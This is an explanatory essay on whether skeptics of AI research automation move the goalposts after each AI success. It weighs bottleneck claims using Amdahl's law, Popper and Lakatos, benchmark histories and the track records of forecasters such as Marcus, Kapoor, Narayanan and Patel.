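# Goalpost-moving charges against skeptics of AI research automation

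## The claims in dispute and the terms used to judge them

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from choosing problems to interpreting results, with little or no human help. The leading AI companies are trying to achieve this. If they succeed, AI systems could design and build their own successors, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, and progress might speed up sharply. Jack Clark, who heads a research institute at the AI company Anthropic, predicted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 it will more likely than not be possible for a person to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and have the system do it.

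Skeptics doubt that AI research will be automated soon, and they usually name something that is missing, such as research taste (skill at choosing problems, designing informative experiments and judging what their results show), continual learning (lasting improvement from experience on the job, without a separate training run) or enough computing power. These are bottleneck claims, meaning claims that one missing ability or resource will hold back AI research automation even as other abilities improve. Critics of the skeptics complain that the missing item changes every time AI systems pass a test. They call this goalpost-moving, which means replacing a test after a machine has passed it, without conceding that the original claim was wrong. Whether a particular accusation is fair depends on what the skeptic originally claimed, and about which part of the work.

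### The steps of AI research

A typical project has about six steps: choosing a problem, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it, interpreting the result and deciding what to do next. Much of the cycle then repeats. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about which parts of this work AI could take over. The table matches their answers to the six steps and adds the bottleneck claim relevant to each.

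| Step | What the interviewees expected in 2024 | Bottleneck claim |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Hard to automate; needs deep reasoning and new ideas | AI lacks research taste |
| Design an experiment | Unclear; they disagreed about how formulaic this is | AI cannot plan open-ended work |
| Write the code | Easier for prototypes and debugging, unclear for performance engineering | AI code is unreliable, or people cannot review it fast enough |
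| Run it | Easier for monitoring, unclear for organizing large training runs | Computing power is scarce |
| Interpret the result | Hard; needs deep reasoning in new situations and high reliability | AI cannot tell which results to trust |
| Decide what to do next | Unclear; part of detailed planning | AI does not abandon a dead end |

Continual learning has no row of its own because it concerns what a researcher carries over from one project to the next.

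The interviewees seem to have been right about which research tasks would be automated first. All eight expected automation over the next five years to center on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. Most underestimated the pace. Only two expected significant automation of research engineering within five years. Less than two years later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Claude could also match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

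The computing-power claim is the only one in the table that is not about what AI systems can do. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered an extreme case in which each employee is replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in thinking. They still expected that computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back. No test of a model's abilities could refute this claim, but a lab making much faster progress on the same hardware would be evidence against it.

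### Amdahl's law

How much does one slow step matter? Computer engineers have a formula for a closely related problem, the gain from speeding up only part of a program, and both sides of this dispute reason in its terms. It is called Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If the whole job originally took one unit of time, the part that AI does not touch still takes 1 − p, and the accelerated part now takes p/s. The speedup is the old total time divided by the new.

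Suppose AI makes its share of the work 100 times faster. If that share is half, the work takes 0.5 + 0.005 of the original time, a speedup of about 2. If the share is nine tenths, it takes 0.1 + 0.009 of the original time, a speedup of about 9. A still faster AI would add little, since the speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is AI's share. That limit is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

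A bottleneck claim is therefore a claim about the size of 1 − p, the share of work that stays slow, and about how long it will stay that size. People often leave the size out. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, warn that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup in the parts that suit AI would bring only a small speedup overall. That holds if about half the work stays slow, but if a tenth does, the overall speedup is about ninefold, which is hard to call small. Anthropic puts the setting of research directions at a single-digit percentage of the work, and argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never acquired good research taste. With s at 100, a share of 9% gives a speedup of about 10 and a share of 1% gives about 50. Anthropic and its critics could therefore agree that AI lacks taste and still expect very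 different speedups, because they disagree about the size of 1 − p.

There is some weak evidence on how much research work AI leaves untouched. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without any AI. Taken literally, that means AI leaves at most a quarter of their work untouched. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and output is not the same as progress. One of the pessimists whom Owen interviewed in 2024 called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. If AI does its share almost instantly, a gain of at most 50% means that at least two thirds of the work is not sped up. The two figures come from different people in different jobs, so they do not settle the question, but a bottleneck claim stated as a share of the work can at least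 be measured.

The question of persistence is harder. In the case where p is nine tenths, the untouched tenth of the work takes up about 92% of the time that remains after the speedup. Researchers will then complain about that step, even if none of them had given it much thought before. For example, Anthropic expects human review to become the constraint once Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Honest observers of a process that is speeding up should therefore be expected to change which bottleneck they name, but the same change should be expected if the skeptics are wrong and every obstacle is going to fall in turn.

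The formula treats the mix of work as fixed, but a lab that can produce code very easily can change the mix, for instance by running many small experiments where it once relied on a senior researcher's hunch. Choosing experiments better can also save computing power. Such substitutions make the real speedup larger than the calculated one. On the other hand, hours are a poor guide to importance. Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time on high-level planning but considered it crucial, and a lab doesn't benefit from solving the wrong problem faster.

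### Timing, sufficiency and necessity

The logical form of a claim matters a good deal, as does the size of the bottleneck. Three forms come up constantly, and people shift between them.

A timing claim is a claim that AI will not do a stated thing before a stated date. In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way" (Scientific American, 1990). A single win was enough to refute him, and the program Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament within the year. Clark's forecast about 2028 is the reverse, a claim that AI will do a stated thing by a stated date. If the date passes and it hasn't happened, that would count against him but not strictly refute him, because he gave only better-than-even odds.

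A sufficiency claim is the claim that an AI that can do a stated task could automate research. Owen showed eight interviewees some proposed tests for AI agents, including implementing a published technique and fixing a bug in code for graphics chips. Six said that a system able to solve the tests could significantly automate AI research and development. A system that solved such tests but left research about as dependent on people as before would refute their claim. The other two objected at the time that real research relies on harder and more open-ended tasks, so they would not be moving the goalposts if they repeated the objection after a model solved the tests.

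A necessity claim is the claim that research cannot be automated without a stated ability. Success without that ability refutes the claim. The best-known example of such a claim is about chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no mere chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might decline a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, thought that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had refuted this, because it could beat almost anyone but could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?" A current necessity claim comes from Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, who do not believe that progress on verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose success a program or fixed metric can check, will lead to broad self-improvement.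 They would be wrong if a lab automated its research with systems that still did badly at everything else. They add that it remains to be seen whether open-ended research ability is on the critical path.

A passed test affects claims about necessity, timing and sufficiency differently. If a skeptic holds that research needs taste, and a model convincingly shows taste next year, her necessity claim survives, since research may well need taste. But any prediction she made that models would take longer to acquire taste is wrong, and she no longer has her reason for doubting that automation is near. If the model has taste and research still depends on people, whoever said that taste would be enough was wrong. That person may be an optimist or a skeptic who once promised to be convinced by it.

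### Popper and Lakatos on revising a claim

Philosophers of science have argued for most of a century about how much someone may revise a claim after a prediction fails, starting with Karl Popper (1902–1994). He held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, which means that some possible observation would show it to be false. His standard example of a theory that failed this test was psychoanalysis. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his case of one man who drowns a child and another who risks his life to save one. A Freudian can explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. Skeptics of AI research automation face a similar accusation, that they treat every failed test as proof of a missing ability and every passed test as proof of a bad test, so no result could count against their view.

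Falsifiability also depends on the form of a statement. A single black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no amount of searching refutes "unicorns exist", because there is always somewhere else to look. One clear counterexample likewise refutes a sufficiency or necessity claim. The claim that some bottleneck will turn up is more like the one about unicorns. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues mention bottlenecks that nobody has recognized yet. There are precedents, such as energy supply for data centers, whose importance became clear only after companies had begun spending hundreds of billions on the centers. The warning is sensible, but as a forecast it is nearly impossible to refute until research is fully automated.

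Popper allowed scientists to keep a theory after a failed prediction, because a prediction always rests on several assumptions, any of which may be wrong. When astronomers in the early 19th century found Uranus straying from the path that Newton's laws implied, they kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Popper contrasted this with the Marxists of his day, who in his view explained away each failed prediction by blaming something like counter-revolutionaries, without saying what to expect next. A change that saves a theory from a failed prediction but predicts nothing new is called an ad hoc revision.

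The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) judged a series of theories rather than a single theory. According to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he held that scientists work within a research program that has a "hard core" of central ideas and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. Each time a prediction fails, they may keep the core and change the belt. The program is progressive if each new version predicts facts that its predecessor did not and some of those predictions come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. In the extract *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos accepts a theory only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts. At first he counted a prediction as novel only if neither the rival programs nor conventional wisdom already implied it. Halley's forecast of a comet's return, based on Newton's theory, easily met this standard.

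Lakatos's account fits AI skepticism fairly closely. The core is the belief that AI will not soon automate research, and the belt is the current reason why, which Lakatos would let the skeptic replace. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on AI progress, applies his distinction to separate "false summits", where people reach an ability and discover that it was not all they had in mind, from denials that serve only to protect a conclusion. The essay advises trusting critics who build new tests and commit to new predictions. Lakatos also required that some of the predictions come true and that they be ones the other side would not have made. If optimists also expect today's models to do badly on a new test, predicting that result does little to support the skeptic's position.

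Davis offers a small example of a revision that falls short. Writing after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996, he granted that events had disproved Hofstadter's prediction but argued that Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. His reason was that Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Davis added that the point would stand even if a later program overcame this advantage at chess, as one did the next year. He had thus excused chess in advance without naming any other task on which the advantage would show.

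Lakatos thought a degenerating research program could recover, so his standard sets no deadline for abandoning one. It can show that a line of argument is degenerating now, which is a weaker conclusion than either side in this dispute usually wants.

### Benchmarks and the AI effect

Most of the predictions at issue concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The construct is the ability that the benchmark's designers want to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that ability. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer helps researchers distinguish between them.

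One example, cited by Anthropic, is CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. The construct is the ability to reproduce research, which Anthropic describes as a prerequisite for original research. If that description is right, the high scores show that AI systems now meet one necessary condition for original research, but they don't show what else it requires.

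Chess was a benchmark long before anyone built one for research. It had strict rules, an undisputed winner and a numerical rating system, and educated people regarded it as a summit of human thought. According to Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, wrote in 1950 that success would force people either to admit that machines could think or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years, a timing claim that missed by about three decades. In 1973 he wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor, which is close to a sufficiency claim about intelligence.

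Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their second match, in May 1997, by examining 200 million positions a second. Many people took the second option Shannon had described, which was to narrow the concept of thinking. Time's *How hard is chess* called the computer a beautiful achievement but "just a machine", with no more of a mind than a flowerpot. When Deep Blue had won a single game in 1996, Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He admitted that he had changed his mind, so the remark is not goalpost-moving in the strict sense, although he went on to name music and literature as activities that do require thought.

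AI researchers had complained for years that once a machine can do something, people stop counting it as intelligence. They call this the AI effect. A popular version, known as Tesler's theorem, defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. The complaint has merit, because many of the people who were unimpressed by Deep Blue would have been astonished by it in 1960. But there was also evidence that the machine played chess differently from people. Ensmenger reports that studies of human players indicated they rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognizing patterns, while Deep Blue searched six to eight moves deep and did little else. A high rating therefore didn't mean the same thing for the computer as it had for a person. Some people within the field also played down the result. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and a pioneer of computer chess, complained in 1997 that the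 field had approached chess the way geneticists would have approached heredity if they had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

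## The charge that skeptics change their claim after each success

The charge of goalpost-moving is stronger as an inductive argument than as a complaint about skeptics' honesty. People have repeatedly named things that AI could not do, and AI systems learned to do many of them soon afterwards, so AI will probably soon overcome the obstacles that skeptics name today, such as research taste. This argument doesn't depend on anyone having argued in bad faith, and it requires no theory of what taste is or how a model might acquire it.

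Anthropic made a version of this charge in June 2026, when it suggested that research taste might be "just another AI capability" that models "fail at for a time, then get good at". Its earlier examples were explaining why a joke is funny, demonstrating theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want) and solving linguistic riddles. Anthropic called this the less conservative reading of its evidence. It granted that today's training methods might not produce good judgment about which problems to work on, and that such judgment might require a new idea rather than more computing power and data. But it thought progress was unlikely to stall, because every ability it could measure had followed the same upward curve, including vaguer ones like code quality.

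Anthropic gave no dates or scores for the jokes and riddles, and did not say who had called them obstacles. The record on benchmarks is easier to check.

### The record

In SWE-bench, a model is given an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, models could fix only a few percent of the bugs at first, but two years later they had saturated the benchmark.

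CORE-Bench, the test of reproducing published results, ended more abruptly. In late 2025 the team that runs it, which includes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. About a week later, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, they reported that the same model scored 78% with a different scaffold, the software that lets a model plan, use tools and work as an agent. When they checked the remaining failures by hand, they found that they had marked correct answers wrong on eight tasks and that a ninth had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The corrected score was 95%. Anyone who had cited the 42% as evidence of what the model could not do would already have been wrong when they cited it.

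Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Phan and colleagues (2025), who created it, reported a best score of 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which is a large rise but not yet saturation. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, did saturate. Its best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

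In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the community that maintains Lean confirmed it was correct. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. He chose the line of attack, combining two ideas from a much simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

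### What forecasters had expected

This record would mean less if most people had expected it. Benjamin Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2030. In October 2026 he reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and Todd estimated that it would have been better to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18.

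Todd himself had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He blames two mistakes. After progress sped up in 2024, he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

His third mistake is closer to the subject here. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which is a bottleneck claim, and he put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by December 2027 at 7%. Many others also expected such a result to take much longer. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, of which the Riemann hypothesis is one, was about 2054. Just before Alpöge's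 announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved in 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Claude did no better when asked about the chance of such an effort succeeding within a 40-day window, answering 0.05%.

Ajeya Cotra abandoned a forecast of AI progress within weeks of making it. She works at METR, which measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. On January 14, 2026, the best model METR had measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, and in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*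 she called her forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's estimate was rough, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours, because the organization was running out of tasks long enough to test the model. Cotra put more weight on the model having solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

She put the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026 at 10% both before and after the revision. She still thought that models were worse than people at "research judgment" and creativity, and that automation would require a surprising amount of progress on both. No model had passed a test of research judgment in the meantime, so she did not move the goalposts by keeping this objection. She did give up one reason for doubt, because she could no longer find a solid trend that, if extrapolated, would rule out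 automation soon.

Other forecasts were too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research in the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench, the scenario's figure for mid-2025 was 85%, but the best model reached 74.5%. A separate group of forecasters expected 88% by the end of that year, and the actual figure was 81%. Of these measures, the speedup of AI software research from using AI is the closest to AI research automation. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this speedup was also smaller than the scenario had implied, mainly because they had lowered their own estimate of it in early 2025.

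### Whether the obstacles are a fair sample

Laplace's rule of succession can quantify this sort of induction. If something happened in s of n past cases, the rule estimates the chance that it will happen in the next case as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose that skeptics named five obstacles and all five were overcome within two years. The rule gives 6/7, or 86%, for the next one. But if the five came from a list of ten, and people forgot the other five because they had not been overcome, the rule gives 6/12, or 50%.

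The gap widens if automating research requires overcoming several more obstacles. The chance of overcoming the next three is 67% using the first list and 15% using the second. These numbers are only illustrative, because the rule treats all obstacles as alike and a single advance might remove several at once. But the conclusion depends heavily on who drew up the list and when.

AI has been slow to overcome some obstacles. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned in 2016 that driverless cars coped badly with snow, rain and anything else they had rarely seen. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he recalls Musk saying in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described self-driving cars as safer than human drivers, so AI did overcome this obstacle,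 but it took about a decade. Household robots are further behind. Marcus predicted in 2022 that AI would still not be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen in 2029. According to Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks says that no humanoid robot in use is even 1% as productive as a person. AI research doesn't require a robot cook, but if jokes and riddles count as precedents for research taste, driving and cooking seem to count too.

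Benchmarks are also a skewed sample because someone has to be able to grade them, so they consist mostly of verifiable tasks. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has improved rapidly on these tasks but see a "growing chasm" between them and open-ended ones. If they are right, even a long, fairly compiled list of benchmarks that AI has beaten is weak evidence about taste.

The Riemann proof answers part of the sampling objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, argues in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that before the proof, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem, so nobody can say it was chosen as an example only because AI solved it. Proving it is still a verifiable task, though.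 Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, and he thinks this includes making AI better at making AI. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such tests capture open-ended research. Proving more theorems will not settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree about AI's ability to prove theorems.

### One skeptic or many

The accusation of bad faith, unlike the induction, requires that the same person made both the old claim and the new one, and "the skeptics" hold very different views. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The newsletter Understanding AI describes skeptics who consider AI practically useless. Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Even if each of these people held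 one view for ten years, a reader who came across them in turn could mistake them for a single skeptic who kept changing claims.

The group also loses members who change their minds. Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued in 2025 that language models were no match for the best human forecasters on political and social questions. He suspected that they were the wrong tool, because they did not seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew that reason because models were now solving important open problems in mathematics, and wrote that AI forecasters were close to human performance. He still thinks his original claim was probably true when he made it. When people like him stop being skeptics on a point, the remaining skeptics are those who cite obstacles that AI has not yet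 overcome. The obstacle that "skeptics" name can therefore change every year even if no individual has moved a goalpost.

Pointing out that different skeptics made the successive claims is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty, but it does little to weaken the inference that AI will overcome the next obstacle too. If ten people each name one obstacle and AI overcomes all ten, an eleventh person who names another has as much reason to doubt it as if one person had named the first ten.

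### Gary Marcus, 2022 to 2026

The charge of moving the goalposts can only be checked one person at a time. Marcus is a useful case because he dates many of his claims, though they mostly concern AGI rather than AI research. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet on five tasks. In April 2024 he offered another in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and followed it in *superhuman agi is not nigh* with a list of ordinary human activities that he seriously doubted AI could manage by the end of 2025. Musk took neither bet. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet with Marcus, and the two set out the terms together in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

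| Date | Marcus's claim | Form | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AGI will need techniques beyond deep learning | Necessity | Open |
| 2022 | AI will not do three of five listed tasks in 2029 | Timing | Open |
| April 2024 | No AI will be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Timing | Right |
| December 2024 | AI will not do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Timing | Open |
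| December 2024 | Doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence | Sufficiency, in a weak form | Untested |
| July 2025 | A forecast of major AI progress on open mathematics problems is "pure fantasy" | Timing | Wrong |
| November 2026 | Current AI could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis without human guidance | Necessity | Untested |

The 2024 list was harder than the 2022 list. The five tasks in 2022 were following a movie, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The 2024 list dropped the cooking and added, among other things, Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. An AI that needs eight out of ten can fail only two, so it would have to manage at least one of those three.

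That doesn't look suspicious given that the deadline was also two years earlier, Brundage agreed to the terms, and Marcus didn't withdraw the older list. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the 2027 bet. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would reach more than two of his proposed achievements before 2030, roughly what it would take for him to lose the 2022 bet.

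Marcus has adjusted the terms of both bets. In June 2024 he added a requirement to the first that a single system do all three tasks. He labeled this a later clarification, and his original definition of AGI already called for intelligence that is "flexible and general", but the requirement narrows what would count. The change to the second bet was to his disadvantage. After a mathematician raised concerns, a footnote limited the proof-translation task to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, and set the standard at 20 papers out of 20.

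In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI still appeared to have solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. That seems harsh. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 at 99%, and two months after Marcus wrote, Alpöge and Claude translated their own enormous proof into Lean. The translation task requires 20 papers from different areas, so it remains formally open, and a panel of judges will make the final decision.

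Mathematics is also where Marcus comes closest to moving a goalpost. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the recent progress, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". After the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* and explained why it mattered less than people thought. He pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that it had relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, while fields like medicine have nothing similar. He compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which also failed to generalize. Marcus replaced his failed claim about timing with a demand for generality, without mentioning his remark about Schmidt or conceding the error.

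Two points count in his defense. He notes that he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. This is the kind of advance commitment Lakatos asked for, although plenty of optimists would have agreed with the prediction. His central claim has also hardly changed. He wrote in 2018 that deep learning is one tool among many, and he can point to the role of Lean, a symbolic system, as partial support, since Lean checks arguments but does not come up with them.

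He is also right that optimists revise their predictions. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk said that it would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. Anyone who bases predictions on past failures should expect that date to slip too.

### Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's record is harder to judge because their main claims have no dates. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. It argues that people and organizations change slowly, which limits how fast AI can transform society, however capable the models are. Because this is a claim about what transformation requires of society, no benchmark score could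 refute it.

After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in the summer of 2025, some of them warmed to the idea of AI as a normal technology. Although this news seemed to favor their view, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told such readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they might not have understood the thesis. If weak models don't support the view, strong models don't count against it either. This position is consistent, but it leaves critics with little to test.

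Kapoor's team declared its own benchmark, CORE-Bench, solved after correcting the grading in the model's favor. When it built the benchmark, the team had also prepared a second, private set of papers to open once an agent passed 80%, and it now opened that set. It also noted that the original tasks covered only code that ran in under 45 minutes and asked for only some of a paper's results. The team did replace a test after a machine had passed it, but this is not goalpost-moving, because the team admitted the pass and had the replacement ready beforehand.

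By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were saying that they take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. This obstacle is inside the AI companies, while the one in their 2025 essay, slow institutions, was mostly outside them. A critic could fairly complain that having two obstacles makes the whole position harder to refute, because if agents learn to do open-ended research, Kapoor and colleagues can still point to slow institutions. On AI research automation, though, they have named a test that agents could pass and have promised to repeat it regularly with better models. They do not say how long they expect "yet" to last, so an agent that passed next year would make their statement out of date without showing that it was wrong when they made it.

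## The defense that a passed test can expose a claim as too narrow

Unlike Kapoor's team, most people don't have a replacement test ready before agents pass the old one, but a skeptic who thinks of a new requirement only afterward may still be reasoning well. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives on the Dwarkesh Podcast, made this case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He granted that the charge of goalpost-moving is often fair, because people easily forget how much progress AI has made in a decade. But if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Models had since acquired general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he and others had thought would be enough for AGI. They still had not automated knowledge work, and the companies selling them were not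 earning trillions of dollars. Patel concluded that his old definition of AGI had been too narrow.

The belief that a system with those abilities could do most knowledge work turned out to be false. That belief was a claim about sufficiency rather than a definition, which can't be false. Patel admits that he would have been wrong, so this is not goalpost-moving in the strict sense. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI benchmarks*, he describes shifting the goalposts as looking for the bottleneck nobody had identified that explains why the models are not more useful. This search is reasonable, but it assumes that the models' limited usefulness comes from a missing ability.

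### When the revision is rational

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows when a revision like Patel's is justified. Suppose a skeptic is 70% confident that any AI able to pass some test B could automate a certain kind of work. If she is right about B, automation should follow fairly soon, so she puts the chance of seeing none within two years at 10%. If B is not enough, she puts that chance at 95%, since models might happen to acquire whatever else they need in the meantime. Models then pass B, two years go by, and nobody has automated the work. Her confidence that B suffices should now be:

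(0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.07 / 0.355 ≈ 0.20

The numerator is the probability that B suffices and no automation follows. The denominator is the total probability that no automation follows. Her confidence that B suffices drops from 70% to about 20%, and a critic who insists that she stand by her original test is asking her to ignore the evidence that no automation followed.

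The drop depends heavily on the 10% figure. If businesses take years to adopt even a fully capable system, she should perhaps have assumed that, even if B suffices, the chance of seeing no automation within two years is 60%. The same calculation then lowers her confidence that B suffices only from 70% to 60%. Patel's defense therefore depends on his view that capable AI would spread quickly.

The calculation doesn't help someone who said that models would not pass B, because it takes as given that they did. If she had also given B a 90% chance of remaining unpassed until 2030 and models passed it in 2026, that forecast was bad, and discovering that B was a poor test doesn't improve it. She also has some reason to expect models to acquire the next ability sooner than she had thought. Automation requires more than she believed, but models are acquiring abilities faster than she believed, so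 her forecast for automation could end up later, earlier or about where it was.

A skeptic can be right about automation because two mistakes cancel out. Someone who thought that passing B would be enough for automation, and that models were ten years from passing it, would have correctly predicted no automation this year, though both beliefs were wrong. Patel described something similar in his summary of the period, writing that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

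Patel also expected to keep revising. He thought that by 2030 the labs would have made significant progress on continual learning, the ability he considers most important, and that he would be saying AI also needs "X, Y, and Z". This is candid, but it limits what he can claim now. Someone who is 70% confident that B suffices should expect automation to follow once models pass it, with a probability of about 65% in the example above. If she already expects to ask for something else, her confidence that B suffices should be low from the start. Patel can therefore claim that continual learning is necessary, but not that it is the last obstacle.

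### Slow adoption or missing ability

Patel anticipated the objection that businesses are slow to adopt new technology, and called it "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He argued that companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and bad hires are expensive. An AI worker with human abilities would be much easier to take on, he said, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy an AI worker it had already vetted. He quoted the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to join an economy immediately and points out that AGI could do the same things.

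The comparison with hiring is a little unfair to the other side, because employers already have contracts, references and courts for dealing with people, and most jobs were designed for people. But the comparison still challenges anyone who thinks today's models could do most office work and that only habit or bureaucracy prevents it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Patel in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from February 2026. He described two fast exponential curves, one for what models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. As an example, he said individual developers and young startups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, many months before large companies, which have to get it through legal, security and compliance reviews. They can all buy the same models, so a missing ability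 can't explain why some start later. Amodei also had money at stake on this view. Fortune (2026) reported that he was spending less on computing power than his rivals because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

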